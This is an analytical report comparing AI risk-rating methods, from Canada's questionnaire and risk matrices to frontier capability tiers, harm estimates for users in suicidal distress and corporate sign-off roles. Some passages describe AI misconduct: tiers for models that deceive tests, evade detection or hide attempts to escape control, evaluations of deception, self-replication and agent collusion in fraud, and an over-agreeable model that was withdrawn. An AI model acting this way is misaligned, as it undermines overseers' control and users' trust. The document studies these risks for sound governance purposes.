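Scores from different years are hard to compare. An earlier version of the Government of Canada's questionnaire had 51 risk questions and a maximum raw score of 126. A score of 65 was Level III on that version and is Level II on the current one, although the same system would probably score higher on the current, longer form. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps officials manage benefit recalculations, the tool scored 30 points and was rated Level I. The government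 published a score of 27 and a Level II rating for a similar tool. A score of 27 would be Level I on both the earlier and current scales, so that result probably comes from another version.

In *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) interviewed two of the officials who oversee the tool. They set the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others, and adjust the scoring as they add questions. One of them, Dawn Hall, said the score lets the government match the strictness of its requirements to the level of risk. But Kaye's organisation, the World Privacy Forum, warns that numerical ratings can create risks of their own when people make errors or misread them, especially if the documentation is poor. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had already listed the scoring among the issues to consider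 in future reviews.

### Crossing likelihood with severity

To use a risk matrix, an assessor only has to judge how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Organisations often use a matrix in a DPIA because the GDPR doesn't prescribe a formula for rating the risk.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, defined both scales in *Privacy Impact Assessment: Knowledge Bases* (2018):

| Level | Severity for the people affected | Likelihood of the threat |
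|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No effect, or a few inconveniences they overcome without any problem | It does not seem possible |
| Limited | Significant inconveniences they can overcome despite a few difficulties | It seems difficult |
| Significant | Significant consequences they should overcome, but with real and serious difficulties | It seems possible |
| Maximum | Significant or even irreversible consequences they may not overcome | It seems extremely easy |

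The CNIL's severity scale transfers well to AI because it is based on what people experience, with examples ranging from unwanted mail to the loss of a job and death. The likelihood scale is a poor fit because it measures how easily a threat could exploit a weakness in the computers, documents or people that handle the data. The CNIL designed it for events such as unauthorised access to records, unwanted changes to them or their disappearance. A chatbot that talks someone into quitting a good job may be working exactly as its developer intended, without any data breach.

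The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has offered a simpler grid in its guidance on DPIAs:

| | Remote | Reasonable possibility | More likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious harm** | Low | High | High |
| **Some impact** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Minimal impact** | Low | Low | Low |

A small organisation can use this grid in an afternoon. For a product with a huge number of users, though, assessors first have to decide whether likelihood means the chance that a particular user is harmed or the chance that anyone is. Suppose a budgeting assistant has 100 million users, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing their home within a year because of its advice. Under the grid, the risk is low if assessors use the chance for a particular user, which is remote. It is also correct to rate the risk as high, because about 1,000 people would lose their homes and it is almost certain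 that at least one will.

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. This can happen even between the top and bottom categories if a cell from one shares an edge with a cell from the other. In the British grid, "high" and "low" share an edge in the top row.

To see what can go wrong there, suppose that "remote" means a chance below 10%:

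- **Harm A** has a 9% chance of happening and would seriously injure 100,000 people. The expected number of injuries, which is the probability multiplied by the number of people, is 9,000. The grid rates it low.
- **Harm B** has an 11% chance of happening and would seriously injure 2,000 people. The expected number is 220. The grid rates it high.

A company that dealt with high risks first would start with the harm that has about a fortieth of the other's expected injuries. The error arises because the two probabilities fall on either side of a threshold, while both injury totals count as "serious harm".

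Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They perform worst when frequent harms are mild and rare ones are severe. He argued that in such cases a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many effects of a chatbot probably follow this pattern, since users often get a slightly annoying answer and very rarely get one that ruins their life.

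Expected loss is arguably not the only thing that matters. A government might reasonably fear one disaster that kills 1,000 people more than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, because a disaster can also overwhelm hospitals or destroy a town. That would justify giving large disasters extra weight, but the grid in the example gives the larger event the lower rating.

A better defence is that people use a matrix when they don't have numbers. If assessors knew that the probability was 9% and the number of victims 100,000, they could multiply the two and wouldn't need a matrix. When they know only that a harm is "unlikely but terrible", using a matrix at least means writing down both judgements. To reduce the damage from using a matrix, they can write the estimated chance per person and the number of people exposed next to each rating, with a range for each. If a plausible change within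 those ranges would move the harm into a different cell, assessors should tell the people making the decision.

### Grading the damage to people's rights

A third approach starts by identifying the people affected and which of their rights a system could harm. In November 2024, the artificial intelligence committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a method of this kind called HUDERIA. Its name comes from the subjects it covers, which are human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It accompanies the Council's treaty on AI, but organisations are not legally required to use it.

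Assessors begin by studying the context in which a system will operate, and they consult people whom it could affect. They then judge each possible harm on four variables:

- **Scale:** how seriously the harm would interfere with someone's rights.
- **Scope:** how many people it would affect.
- **Reversibility:** how far those people could be restored to their earlier position.
- **Probability:** how likely the harm is.

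The last step is a plan to reduce the harms. The first three variables closely follow the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which judge severity by the scale of an impact, its scope and whether anyone can remedy it.

Separating these variables makes it harder for many small inconveniences to outweigh a disaster for a few people. Suppose a university uses a model to mark essays. The model gives 50,000 students slightly unhelpful comments, which they can ignore. It also falsely accuses 40 students of cheating, and the university expels them. If a points system counted each unhelpful comment as 1 and each expulsion as 500, the comments would total 50,000 points and the expulsions 20,000, so the university would improve the comments first. A rights-based assessor would start with the expulsions, because they deprive people of an education and are hard to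 undo, since even students who win an appeal may have lost a year.

Averages can hide a badly hit group in much the same way. Suppose a government uses a model to translate 100,000 asylum interviews. For 98,000 applicants, the model makes a serious mistake in 1% of interviews, or 980. The other 2,000 speak a language that the model handles poorly, and it makes a serious mistake in 51% of their interviews, or 1,020. The average error rate is 2%, which may look acceptable for a difficult task. But more than half of the mistakes fall on 2% of the applicants, and each of those people has about an even chance of going through the process with a badly garbled account of why they fled.

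Assessors using a rights-based method would naturally rate the risk to those 2,000 people separately, though they would still have to think of dividing the results by language. Canada's questionnaire also covers how a system performs for people with different characteristics. Since 2023, Canada has required an analysis by factors such as gender, age, disability and race, though the 2024 directive did not make it mandatory at Level I. A Canadian assessment may therefore contain information about a badly affected group, but the resulting points are added to the same total as all the others.

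HUDERIA leaves a lot of room for judgement about how to combine its four variables, so two careful teams could rate the same model differently. One might treat an irreversible harm as serious however unlikely it is, while the other gives more weight to probability. An organisation could settle this with a written rule, for example that no harm rated as both grave and irreversible can receive a low risk rating. That would make the ratings more consistent, but it would also flag a lot of very unlikely events.

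Some effects also have no obvious victim. A model that makes millions of people slightly less willing to trust the news may weaken public debate without clearly violating anyone's rights. HUDERIA includes harm to democracy, but assessors would still struggle to say how serious a small loss of trust is or how a country would reverse it, and no single person could describe the harm from their own experience.

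### Matching a model to a capability tier

Frontier developers usually rate the model itself. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of three kinds of risk. A shortened version looks like this:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Help that public sources also provide, or practical help with known kinds of attack | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful weaknesses | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack, without human help |
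| CBRN weapons | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help for experts | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help to make a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat with no human involved |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it to | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests | Outperforms the best experts, works alone for long periods and can hide attempts to escape human control |

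To place a model in a tier, OpenAI tests it before deployment and compares the results with performance levels it set in advance. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached the next tier, but a strong result doesn't establish that it has, because each test measures only a stand-in for the real capability. OpenAI therefore also considers evidence such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, consultations and more expensive outside evaluations. The final placement is a "holistic judgment", so two people with the same test results could place a model differently.

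OpenAI treats uncertainty more cautiously than Canada does. It regards a test result as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do, since users may later find ways to get better performance from it. OpenAI has also treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. In Canada's questionnaire, an unknown answer to a risk question lowers the rating.

OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory. In its section on that risk, OpenAI writes that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but it doesn't describe a tier. The loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement, yet OpenAI wrote descriptions for all three. The gap affects later decisions because OpenAI reviews the tiers for each kind of risk when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, and it has no tiers to review for manipulation.

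Capability tiers, like any test of the model alone, leave out what people will do with it. Suppose Model A is at Tier 1 for cyber offense. Criminals use it in 20,000 attacks of a familiar kind, each costing the victim $20,000, for a total of $400 million. Model B is at Tier 2, but its developer gives it only to 30 vetted security researchers. One of them misuses it in an attack that costs $5 million, so misuse of Model A has caused 80 times as much damage despite its lower tier.

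OpenAI also considers the scale and probability of harm and the strength of its safeguards, although its framework gives no probabilities. A tier can serve as a warning before any damage has happened. If a model could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, it would be reckless to wait for data on how many novices had tried. This reasoning is weaker for gradual effects on millions of people, which may depend more on how many people use a product and how they use it than on how capable its model is.

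### Yellow for persuasion

Another laboratory did assign ratings for persuasion. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) rates models with three zones, each of which comes with a response:

- **Green:** developers can deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** they should strengthen safeguards and control the deployment.
- **Red:** they should suspend development or deployment until they have reduced the risk enough.

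The lab sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable outcomes. It bases both on where a model is deployed, who or what poses the threat, and which capability makes the threat possible. In principle, the lines therefore reflect conditions outside the model as well as its capabilities. The lab applied the scheme to 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers, all available by 10 July 2025. It assessed seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

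No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow zone for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Only some models designed for step-by-step reasoning reached it for deception or self-replication. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and newer models tended to have lower safety scores in that area. All of these models are now more than a year old, so the results do not rate current products.

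The lab counted persuasion as successful when a dialogue significantly shifted the opinions of a person or of another model. That is a reasonable measure of capability, but it leaves out most of what would make persuasion harmful, such as the persuader's aim and whether the effect lasts. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect mostly did not last. A shift in another model's opinion may also be weak evidence of how a person would respond.

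The yellow rating also called for a response that was sometimes impossible, because a developer can't bring a model's deployment back under control once it has published the weights. Thirteen of the 18 models had openly available weights, and only five were closed. If most of the 18 (at least ten) were yellow for persuasion, at least five of the yellow models must have been open.

These results suggest that persuasion can be rated, since the Shanghai lab set a threshold and placed models on both sides of it. But if most models fall in the same zone, their rating doesn't help anyone choose between them. A more useful scale might distinguish a model that can shift an opinion for an hour from one that can shift it for six months. It might also distinguish persuasion in a voluntary debate from persuasion in a hidden campaign. A developer can probably detect a hidden campaign only after release,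 and for these campaigns the scale could state what level of activity counts as serious.

The lab tested collusion by having several AI agents work together on fraud, but it did not assign this risk a zone. It explained that nobody can assess a systemic risk of this kind from a model's capabilities alone. Many societal effects share that difficulty, probably including persuasion at the scale of an election.

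### What the ratings are worth

Despite these faults, ratings are quick to produce. At ten minutes a question, a team could answer Canada's 106 questions in about 18 hours, while a trial with a three-month follow-up takes most of a year to plan, run and analyse. A company with 200 products can't study each of them in depth. A rough rating can help it choose the 20 that need a closer look, provided that it also checks a few of the others to see what the rating misses.

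Rating scales also help an organisation treat similar systems alike. Without one, a nervous manager might demand a full review of a spelling checker while another approves a benefits tool in an afternoon. Cox's criticism doesn't show that unaided judgement would do better, because a manager relying on it can rank two risks in the wrong order just as easily. A published scale at least lets outsiders find the mistake.

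The explanation published with a rating may be more useful than the rating itself, such as "Level II". For William Tao, a Canadian immigration lawyer, the published assessments are the main public source of information about the software that sorts his clients' applications, Kaye reports. In one case, the immigration department also published its analysis of how a tool affects different groups. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin influenced how the department categorised applicants.

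Good explanations depend on who fills in the form. The officials Kaye interviewed said that IT departments had often completed the early assessments alone. The results improved when departments brought in legal experts and people who knew the service. Ratings based on a matrix or a capability tier would also depend on who makes them, because an engineer may know how often a model makes a mistake but is less likely than a welfare adviser to know that a missed payment leads to eviction.

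The four methods need different information and suit different tasks:

| Method | What assessors need | What it suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points questionnaire | Facts about one system and the decision it supports | Sorting many similar systems in one organisation | A grave harm in a system that otherwise scores low |
| Likelihood-by-severity matrix | A rough judgement of both for each harm | A first pass through a list of harms | The number of people, and large differences within a cell |
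| Rights-based rating | Who could suffer, how badly, and whether they could recover | Severe harm to a small group | Slight effects spread over a whole society |
| Capability tiers or zones | Tests, with thresholds set in advance | Weapons and cyberattacks, before anyone has been hurt | How many people use the model, and what they do with it |

A frontier developer can use different schemes for different purposes. Capability tiers are the best starting point for help with weapons, where one successful attack could kill many people and testers can measure at least part of the relevant skill. A rights-based rating is more informative for a product that affects people's income, health or education, and it should give separate results for any group that might fare much worse than the average. A matrix can help a team decide which harms to study first, but the finished assessment should include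 the estimates behind the matrix. A points questionnaire is useful mainly for firms that build many narrow tools on the model, because Canada's version, at least, assumes that someone can describe the decision a system supports.

Developers should treat uncertainty as cautiously as OpenAI does, whichever method they use. If Canada's questionnaire gave each unanswered risk question its maximum score, a team that couldn't answer eight questions worth four points each would add 32 points to its score. That is 19% of the maximum total, often enough to move a system up a level, so the team would have a good reason to find the answers before submitting the form.

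## A worked rating for a harm spread over a billion users

Some people talk to a chat assistant while thinking about suicide. Its replies may help many of them, but some could leave a person worse off. To rate this risk, an assessor needs several numbers that nobody has measured. The assessor must also decide whether to rate the danger to one user, to all users together or from a single incident, and in this case that choice affects the rating more than the missing numbers do.

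### How many people talk to it in distress

The best public estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For an assistant with an assumed 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 1.8 million people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February, for which the same rate would give at least 1.35 million people.

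The 0.15% dates from October 2025, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer figure. Its first report on teenagers, in October 2026, covered how long they use ChatGPT, which is under 15 minutes a day on average (The Indian Express, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*). On 30 October, OpenAI announced a Community Safety Report, with the first edition due in early 2027 and updates every six months (Engadget, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). It will cover violence prevention, other community safety issues and how well the safeguards work (Sina, *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告*, 2026). The report could include a new figure for users in distress, but OpenAI has not clearly promised one.

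Signs of distress this rare are hard to count. Suppose 0.10% of users are at risk. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else would flag 0.15% of users, nearly half of whom would not be at risk. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that its estimates may change materially. The figure also leaves out people who only hint at what they are thinking. But if the true share were half or double the estimate, the final result would only halve or double, and the next step could be wrong by far more.

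### From 1.8 million people to 180

Assume the assistant leaves 1 in 10,000 of these people seriously worse off than they would have been without it, for example because they put off asking for help or harmed themselves. That comes to 180 people a week.

OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update led to 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards across several areas of mental health. If safeguards prevented the same share of the harm, 36 to 63 people a week would still be harmed.

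| Step | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.2 billion | Assumption |
| Share showing explicit signs | 0.15% | OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT |
| People in distress each week | 1.8 million | Arithmetic |
| Share whose outcome the assistant worsens, before safeguards | 1 in 10,000 | Assumption, with no data behind it |
| People worse off each week | 180 | Arithmetic |
| Share of harm that safeguards prevent | 65 to 80% | Assumption, based on a fall in poor replies |
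| People still worse off each week | 63 to 36 | Arithmetic |

The lower figure of 36 is probably too hopeful, because the 80% reduction applies to emotional reliance on the assistant, and OpenAI's estimate for suicide and self-harm was 65%. Both percentages also measure the reduction in bad replies, and the replies that the update fixed may have been the less dangerous ones. If the fixed replies caused only 30% of the harm, 126 people a week would still be harmed. Deciding which replies are bad also involves judgement, and the clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

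Later improvements are harder to include. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI did not give the starting rate. A rise from 60% to 90% would cut unsafe responses by three quarters, while a rise from 40% to 60% would cut them by only a third.

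The assumed 1 in 10,000 matters most. The table shows what happens if it is ten times too high or too low.

| Assumed rate | Worse off each week before safeguards | If safeguards prevent 65% | If safeguards prevent 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 18 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 180 | 63 | 36 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,800 | 630 | 360 |

### Checking the assumed rate

Suicide figures for the general population provide a rough check on the top of this range. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week, and reasoned that if 10% of them use ChatGPT, 1,500 are users. The worldwide total is about 720,000 a year, or nearly 14,000 a week, according to World Health Organization data. An assistant with 1.2 billion users reaches about 15% of the world's population, so about 2,000 of its users would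 die by suicide each week if their rate matched everyone else's.

If all 1,800 people in the highest case died, the assistant would be responsible for about nine in ten suicides among its users, which isn't credible. The highest case is plausible only if most of the worsened outcomes are less severe than death. Assessors should therefore split the total by severity, even if they have to guess the share at each level.

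Tests with simulated users give much larger numbers. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), which used a language model to play people in crisis, reports a "high-intensity harm rate" of 10 to 23% for GPT-5.5 and 8 to 12% for Claude. Applied to 1.8 million people, the GPT-5.5 range would mean 180,000 to 414,000 people receiving a harmful reply each week. But the test measured replies in simulated crises, and a harmful reply doesn't always change what a person does. If 1 in 1,000 of the people who received one were seriously harmed, that would be 180 to 414 people a week. The main unknown is therefore how often a harmful reply leads to serious harm.

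Reports of actual cases don't supply that number. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines 185 accounts from people who believed that chatbots had contributed to mental health harm. The accounts were self-selected, and the study was not intended to estimate how common such harm is or to determine whether chatbots caused it.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched a public database for cases in which AI systems encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. This estimate is not a count of known victims, because only six of the 12 entries described individual people. Three described safety tests, and three were composites based on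 broader statements, including one by OpenAI about its users.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The range before safeguards, 18 to 1,800, is exactly at that limit. After safeguards, the range is about 4 to 630, a factor of 175. By their standard, an assessor who considers the whole range plausible should not publish 63 or 36 as an estimate of how many people the assistant harms. The numbers are still useful for showing how a rating depends on its assumptions.

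### The people it helps

The assistant may also persuade someone to call a friend, or help them get through a bad night. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Benefits were widespread. Most participants were already receiving clinical care, and the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. Without a chatbot, some of them might not have told anyone about their concerns.

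The survey can't show how many people AI helped, because it had no comparison group and relied on participants' own accounts. Someone who felt better after a conversation might have felt better anyway, and people whom a chatbot had badly harmed may have been less likely to take part. Varadarajan and colleagues note that clinical trials of specialised chatbots have reported fewer symptoms in people with mild to moderate problems. But those trials tend to exclude people in acute danger, so they provide little evidence about the 1.8 million. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer, also says the benefits may be real, but that people are using these systems without clinical validation or shared standards.

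The benefit estimate should therefore have as wide a range as the harm estimate. The table compares the two before any safeguards are applied, counting one person seriously helped as equal to one person seriously harmed.

| | Helps 1 in 100,000 | Helps 1 in 10,000 | Helps 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harms 1 in 100,000** | Equal | 162 more helped each week | 1,782 more helped |
| **Harms 1 in 10,000** | 162 more harmed | Equal | 1,620 more helped |
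| **Harms 1 in 1,000** | 1,782 more harmed | 1,620 more harmed | Equal |

Nobody knows which cell is right, or even whether the assistant does more good than harm to people in this state. This uncertainty is a reason not to treat a blanket refusal to discuss suicide as the safe choice, since refusing would also cut off anyone the conversation was helping.

A benefit to one person doesn't excuse a preventable harm to another, though, so the developer should fix the bad replies if it can do so without spoiling the good ones. But safeguards can remove some of the benefit. In the survey, people with more severe conditions were less supportive of having a chatbot escalate a crisis, so an assistant that always escalated might drive away the people at greatest risk. Participants also ranked honesty above warmth, which the developer of the warm chat model should take seriously.

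### Four ratings of the same facts

The rating on the British likelihood-by-severity grid is low if the risk is assessed for one person in distress. The harm is serious, but a 1 in 10,000 chance in a week is remote. Someone who talked to the assistant while in distress every week for a year would face a total risk of about 1 in 190, which most assessors would probably still call remote.

Counting everyone affected, 36 to 63 people a week is about 1,900 to 3,300 cases a year. No standard scale exists for such totals, so this example treats 10 cases of serious harm a year as medium, 100 as high and 1,000 as very high. On that scale the risk is very high, which is a very different rating from the one reached without counting everyone.

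A capability tier describes what a model can do, and OpenAI has no tier for replies to people in distress. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, but that rating doesn't show how the model would answer someone in crisis. More capable models may be safer in this respect. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

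A severity floor of more than 50 deaths in a single incident would exclude this harm, because each conversation is a separate incident, usually with one person at risk. A faulty update could arguably count as one incident with many victims, and the over-agreeable model that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 might have been an example. But a low, steady rate of bad replies from an unchanged model would still not count.

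| Method | Unit | Rating at 1 in 10,000 | Rating if the rate is ten times lower or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | One person in distress | Low | Low in both cases |
| Expected number | All users, over a year | Very high | High if lower, very high if higher |
| Capability tier | The model | None | None in both cases |
| Severity floor | One incident | Negligible | Negligible in both cases |

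Changing the unit moves the rating from negligible to very high, whereas changing the assumed rate by a factor of 100 moves it by one level at most. A developer that wanted a reassuring rating could get one by choosing a suitable unit, without disputing any of the evidence.

### Why one unit isn't enough

A user deciding whether to talk to the assistant would reasonably want to know the risk per person. The developer makes one decision for 1.2 billion people, so it should start with the total number of cases. It can't dismiss 3,000 cases a year just because each user was unlikely to be affected.

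Totals have a serious weakness, however, because they partly measure a product's popularity. Suppose a small rival's assistant has a million users, 0.15% of them are in distress, and it worsens the outcome for 1 in 1,000 of those people. The total, about 78 cases a year, rates only medium on the invented scale, even though the assistant is ten times as dangerous to each person in distress as the larger one. If every user of the larger assistant switched to it, the weekly harm before safeguards would rise from 180 to 1,800.

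An assessment should therefore report both the total and the rate. The total shows how much harm is at stake, and the rate helps the developer tell whether its product is unusually dangerous or just widely used.

### The group most at risk

As with the mistranslated asylum interviews, a small group may suffer much of the harm. Suppose that 36,000 of the 1.8 million people are under 18, and that the assistant worsens the outcome for 1 in 500 of them. They would account for 72 of the 180 weekly cases, so 2% of the people would suffer 40% of the harm. The rate for everyone else would be about 1 in 16,000.

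Those figures are invented, but the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives good reason to look for such a group. People who had thought about suicide in the past year described more harmful chatbot behaviour and more reliance on AI than other participants did.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched its version for teenagers and half afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. It used 607 of the prompts to check whether the product would alert parents to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The alerts often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media said it had linked some of the accounts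 for long enough, but alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI's objection may explain some of the missing alerts, but a teenager in a first crisis may also lack weeks of such conversations.

The developer also has to know which users are teenagers. In a separate test, researchers used accounts registered to adults and told ChatGPT repeatedly that they were young, in some cases that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the ages in its replies but did not switch the accounts to the teen version. If the developer used the same system to divide its data by age, it would count such teenagers as adults and leave them out of the rate it reported for teenagers.

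### Writing the rating down

An entry for this harm could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | Cases of serious harm a year across all users, with the weekly risk per person in distress alongside |
| Rating | Provisionally very high in total and low per person, assuming a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
| Range | About 190 to 33,000 cases a year after safeguards |
| Worst-affected group | Possibly under-18s. Not rated, because the developer can't reliably identify them |
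| Most important assumption | How often the assistant worsens the outcome for someone in distress |
| Benefit | Unknown, and possibly larger than the harm |
| Evidence needed | A trial that follows people after the conversation, and health records linked with consent |

The entry is longer than a one-word rating like "low", but it lets a reader disagree with a particular number and work out what would change.

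### What evidence would settle it

Measuring the assumed rate directly would take an enormous study. Suppose 10 in 10,000 people in distress would come to serious harm during the study anyway, and the assistant raises this to 11. By the usual calculation, researchers would need about 1.6 million people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to track every participant, and they could not ethically assign people in crisis to a version they believed was worse.

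A more practical trial would compare the current assistant with one that the developer hopes is safer, and would measure something more common than serious harm, such as whether people contact a friend, a doctor or a helpline within two days of a conversation. If 20% of people did so after talking to the current assistant, about 6,500 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 22%. Researchers would still need other evidence that such contact prevents harm, but the trial would help show whether different replies change what people do.

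The developer could also ask people what happened afterwards. OpenAI's February update announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom the company can notify when the user may need support. With the user's consent, researchers could follow up with the user and the contact. Their answers could reveal ways the assistant fails, but would not give a reliable rate for other users, because the sample would include only people who had chosen to use the feature.

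Mengesha and colleagues suggest tracking trends, which are less sensitive to errors that stay the same from year to year. If the number of users in distress rose by a third, from 1.35 million to 1.8 million a week, while serious cases rose by 20%, the number of serious cases per user in distress would have fallen by 10%. The developer could learn this without knowing the true number of cases, provided it detected about the same share of them in both periods. News coverage that prompted more people to come forward would change that share.

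Current reporting laws are unlikely to supply the missing data. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the California and New York laws on frontier AI cover only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control, and don't require public disclosure. The EU makes providers of the most capable models report serious incidents, but its definition leaves out many harms, and no authority has to combine or publish the reports. Lawsuits may reveal more about individual conversations. A court in California has grouped several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. Evidence from those cases could show how safeguards failed for particular people, but not how many of the 1.8 million had a similar experience.

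## Deciding inside the company: acceptance rules and who signs

The developer's assessment of the warm chat model rates the risk from unsafe medical advice, marks emotional dependence as "not rated" and lists the studies that would fill the gap. The product team wants to launch next week. Somebody has to decide whether the residual risk is low enough, ideally under an acceptance rule that the company wrote before it saw the results. Even a good rule gives little protection if the person applying it also wrote the assessment and will earn a bonus from the launch.

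### Four roles

The decision involves four jobs:

- the **author** gathers the evidence and writes the assessment;
- the **challenger** looks for mistakes and argues for the conclusion that the author rejected;
- the **decider** approves, delays or refuses the release, and signs;
- the **overruler** can reverse that decision.

A company can give two of these jobs to one person, but every combination has a drawback. An author who also decides will rarely judge her own evidence insufficient. A challenger who reports to the decider may soften an objection to stay on good terms with him. If the person who can overrule the decision hears about a release afterwards, they can only withdraw the model, and by then millions of people may have used it.

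### Who does what at four developers

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the scaling policy. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in July 2026, these two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

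Sending the feedback along is a good idea because it lets directors see which objections the executives rejected, but they see them after the decision. The exception is when marginal risk (the risk that Anthropic's models add to that from other companies' models) "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Trust must then approve the report themselves. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role was major. If the two executives do, they could avoid the extra approval by calling it minor.

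Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a lot of power for one person. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. Anthropic has added some protection against abuse. Staff can report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer must also go to a board member. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, so many readers who know the work could notice a misleading passage.

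OpenAI more clearly separates the people who challenge an assessment from the person who makes the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff compile one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.

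The group is less independent than this division suggests. OpenAI says its leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group can't "filibuster". This stops advisers from blocking a release by never finishing their review, but it also lets the chief executive go ahead without hearing their advice.

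Above him, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision, but neither is required to use these powers. The phrase "may be reviewed", which OpenAI used in November 2026, doesn't require a review either. For EU purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversee systemic risk.

A challenger needs staff and time as well as a formal role. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from 2025 that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led preparedness work, answered that automation had helped the company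 strike "a good balance". He may be right about tests that a computer can run, but automation is less help to a challenger who needs time to work out what the tests left out.

Google DeepMind gives the decision to a committee. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), staff write a safety case once a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The company makes the model generally available only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the case adequate. An earlier version of the framework named the company's AGI Safety Council as one example of such a body, but outsiders can't tell from the word "appropriate" which body will decide. A committee is harder for one executive to dominate, but its members can each assume that someone else has read the full safety case.

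Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft sends its assessment results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. The officers or their delegates make the final decision. Microsoft is unusual in placing the framework under its independent internal audit as well as its board.

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
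| Author | Internal experts | Staff who compile the capability and safeguard reports | Staff who write the safety case | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards |
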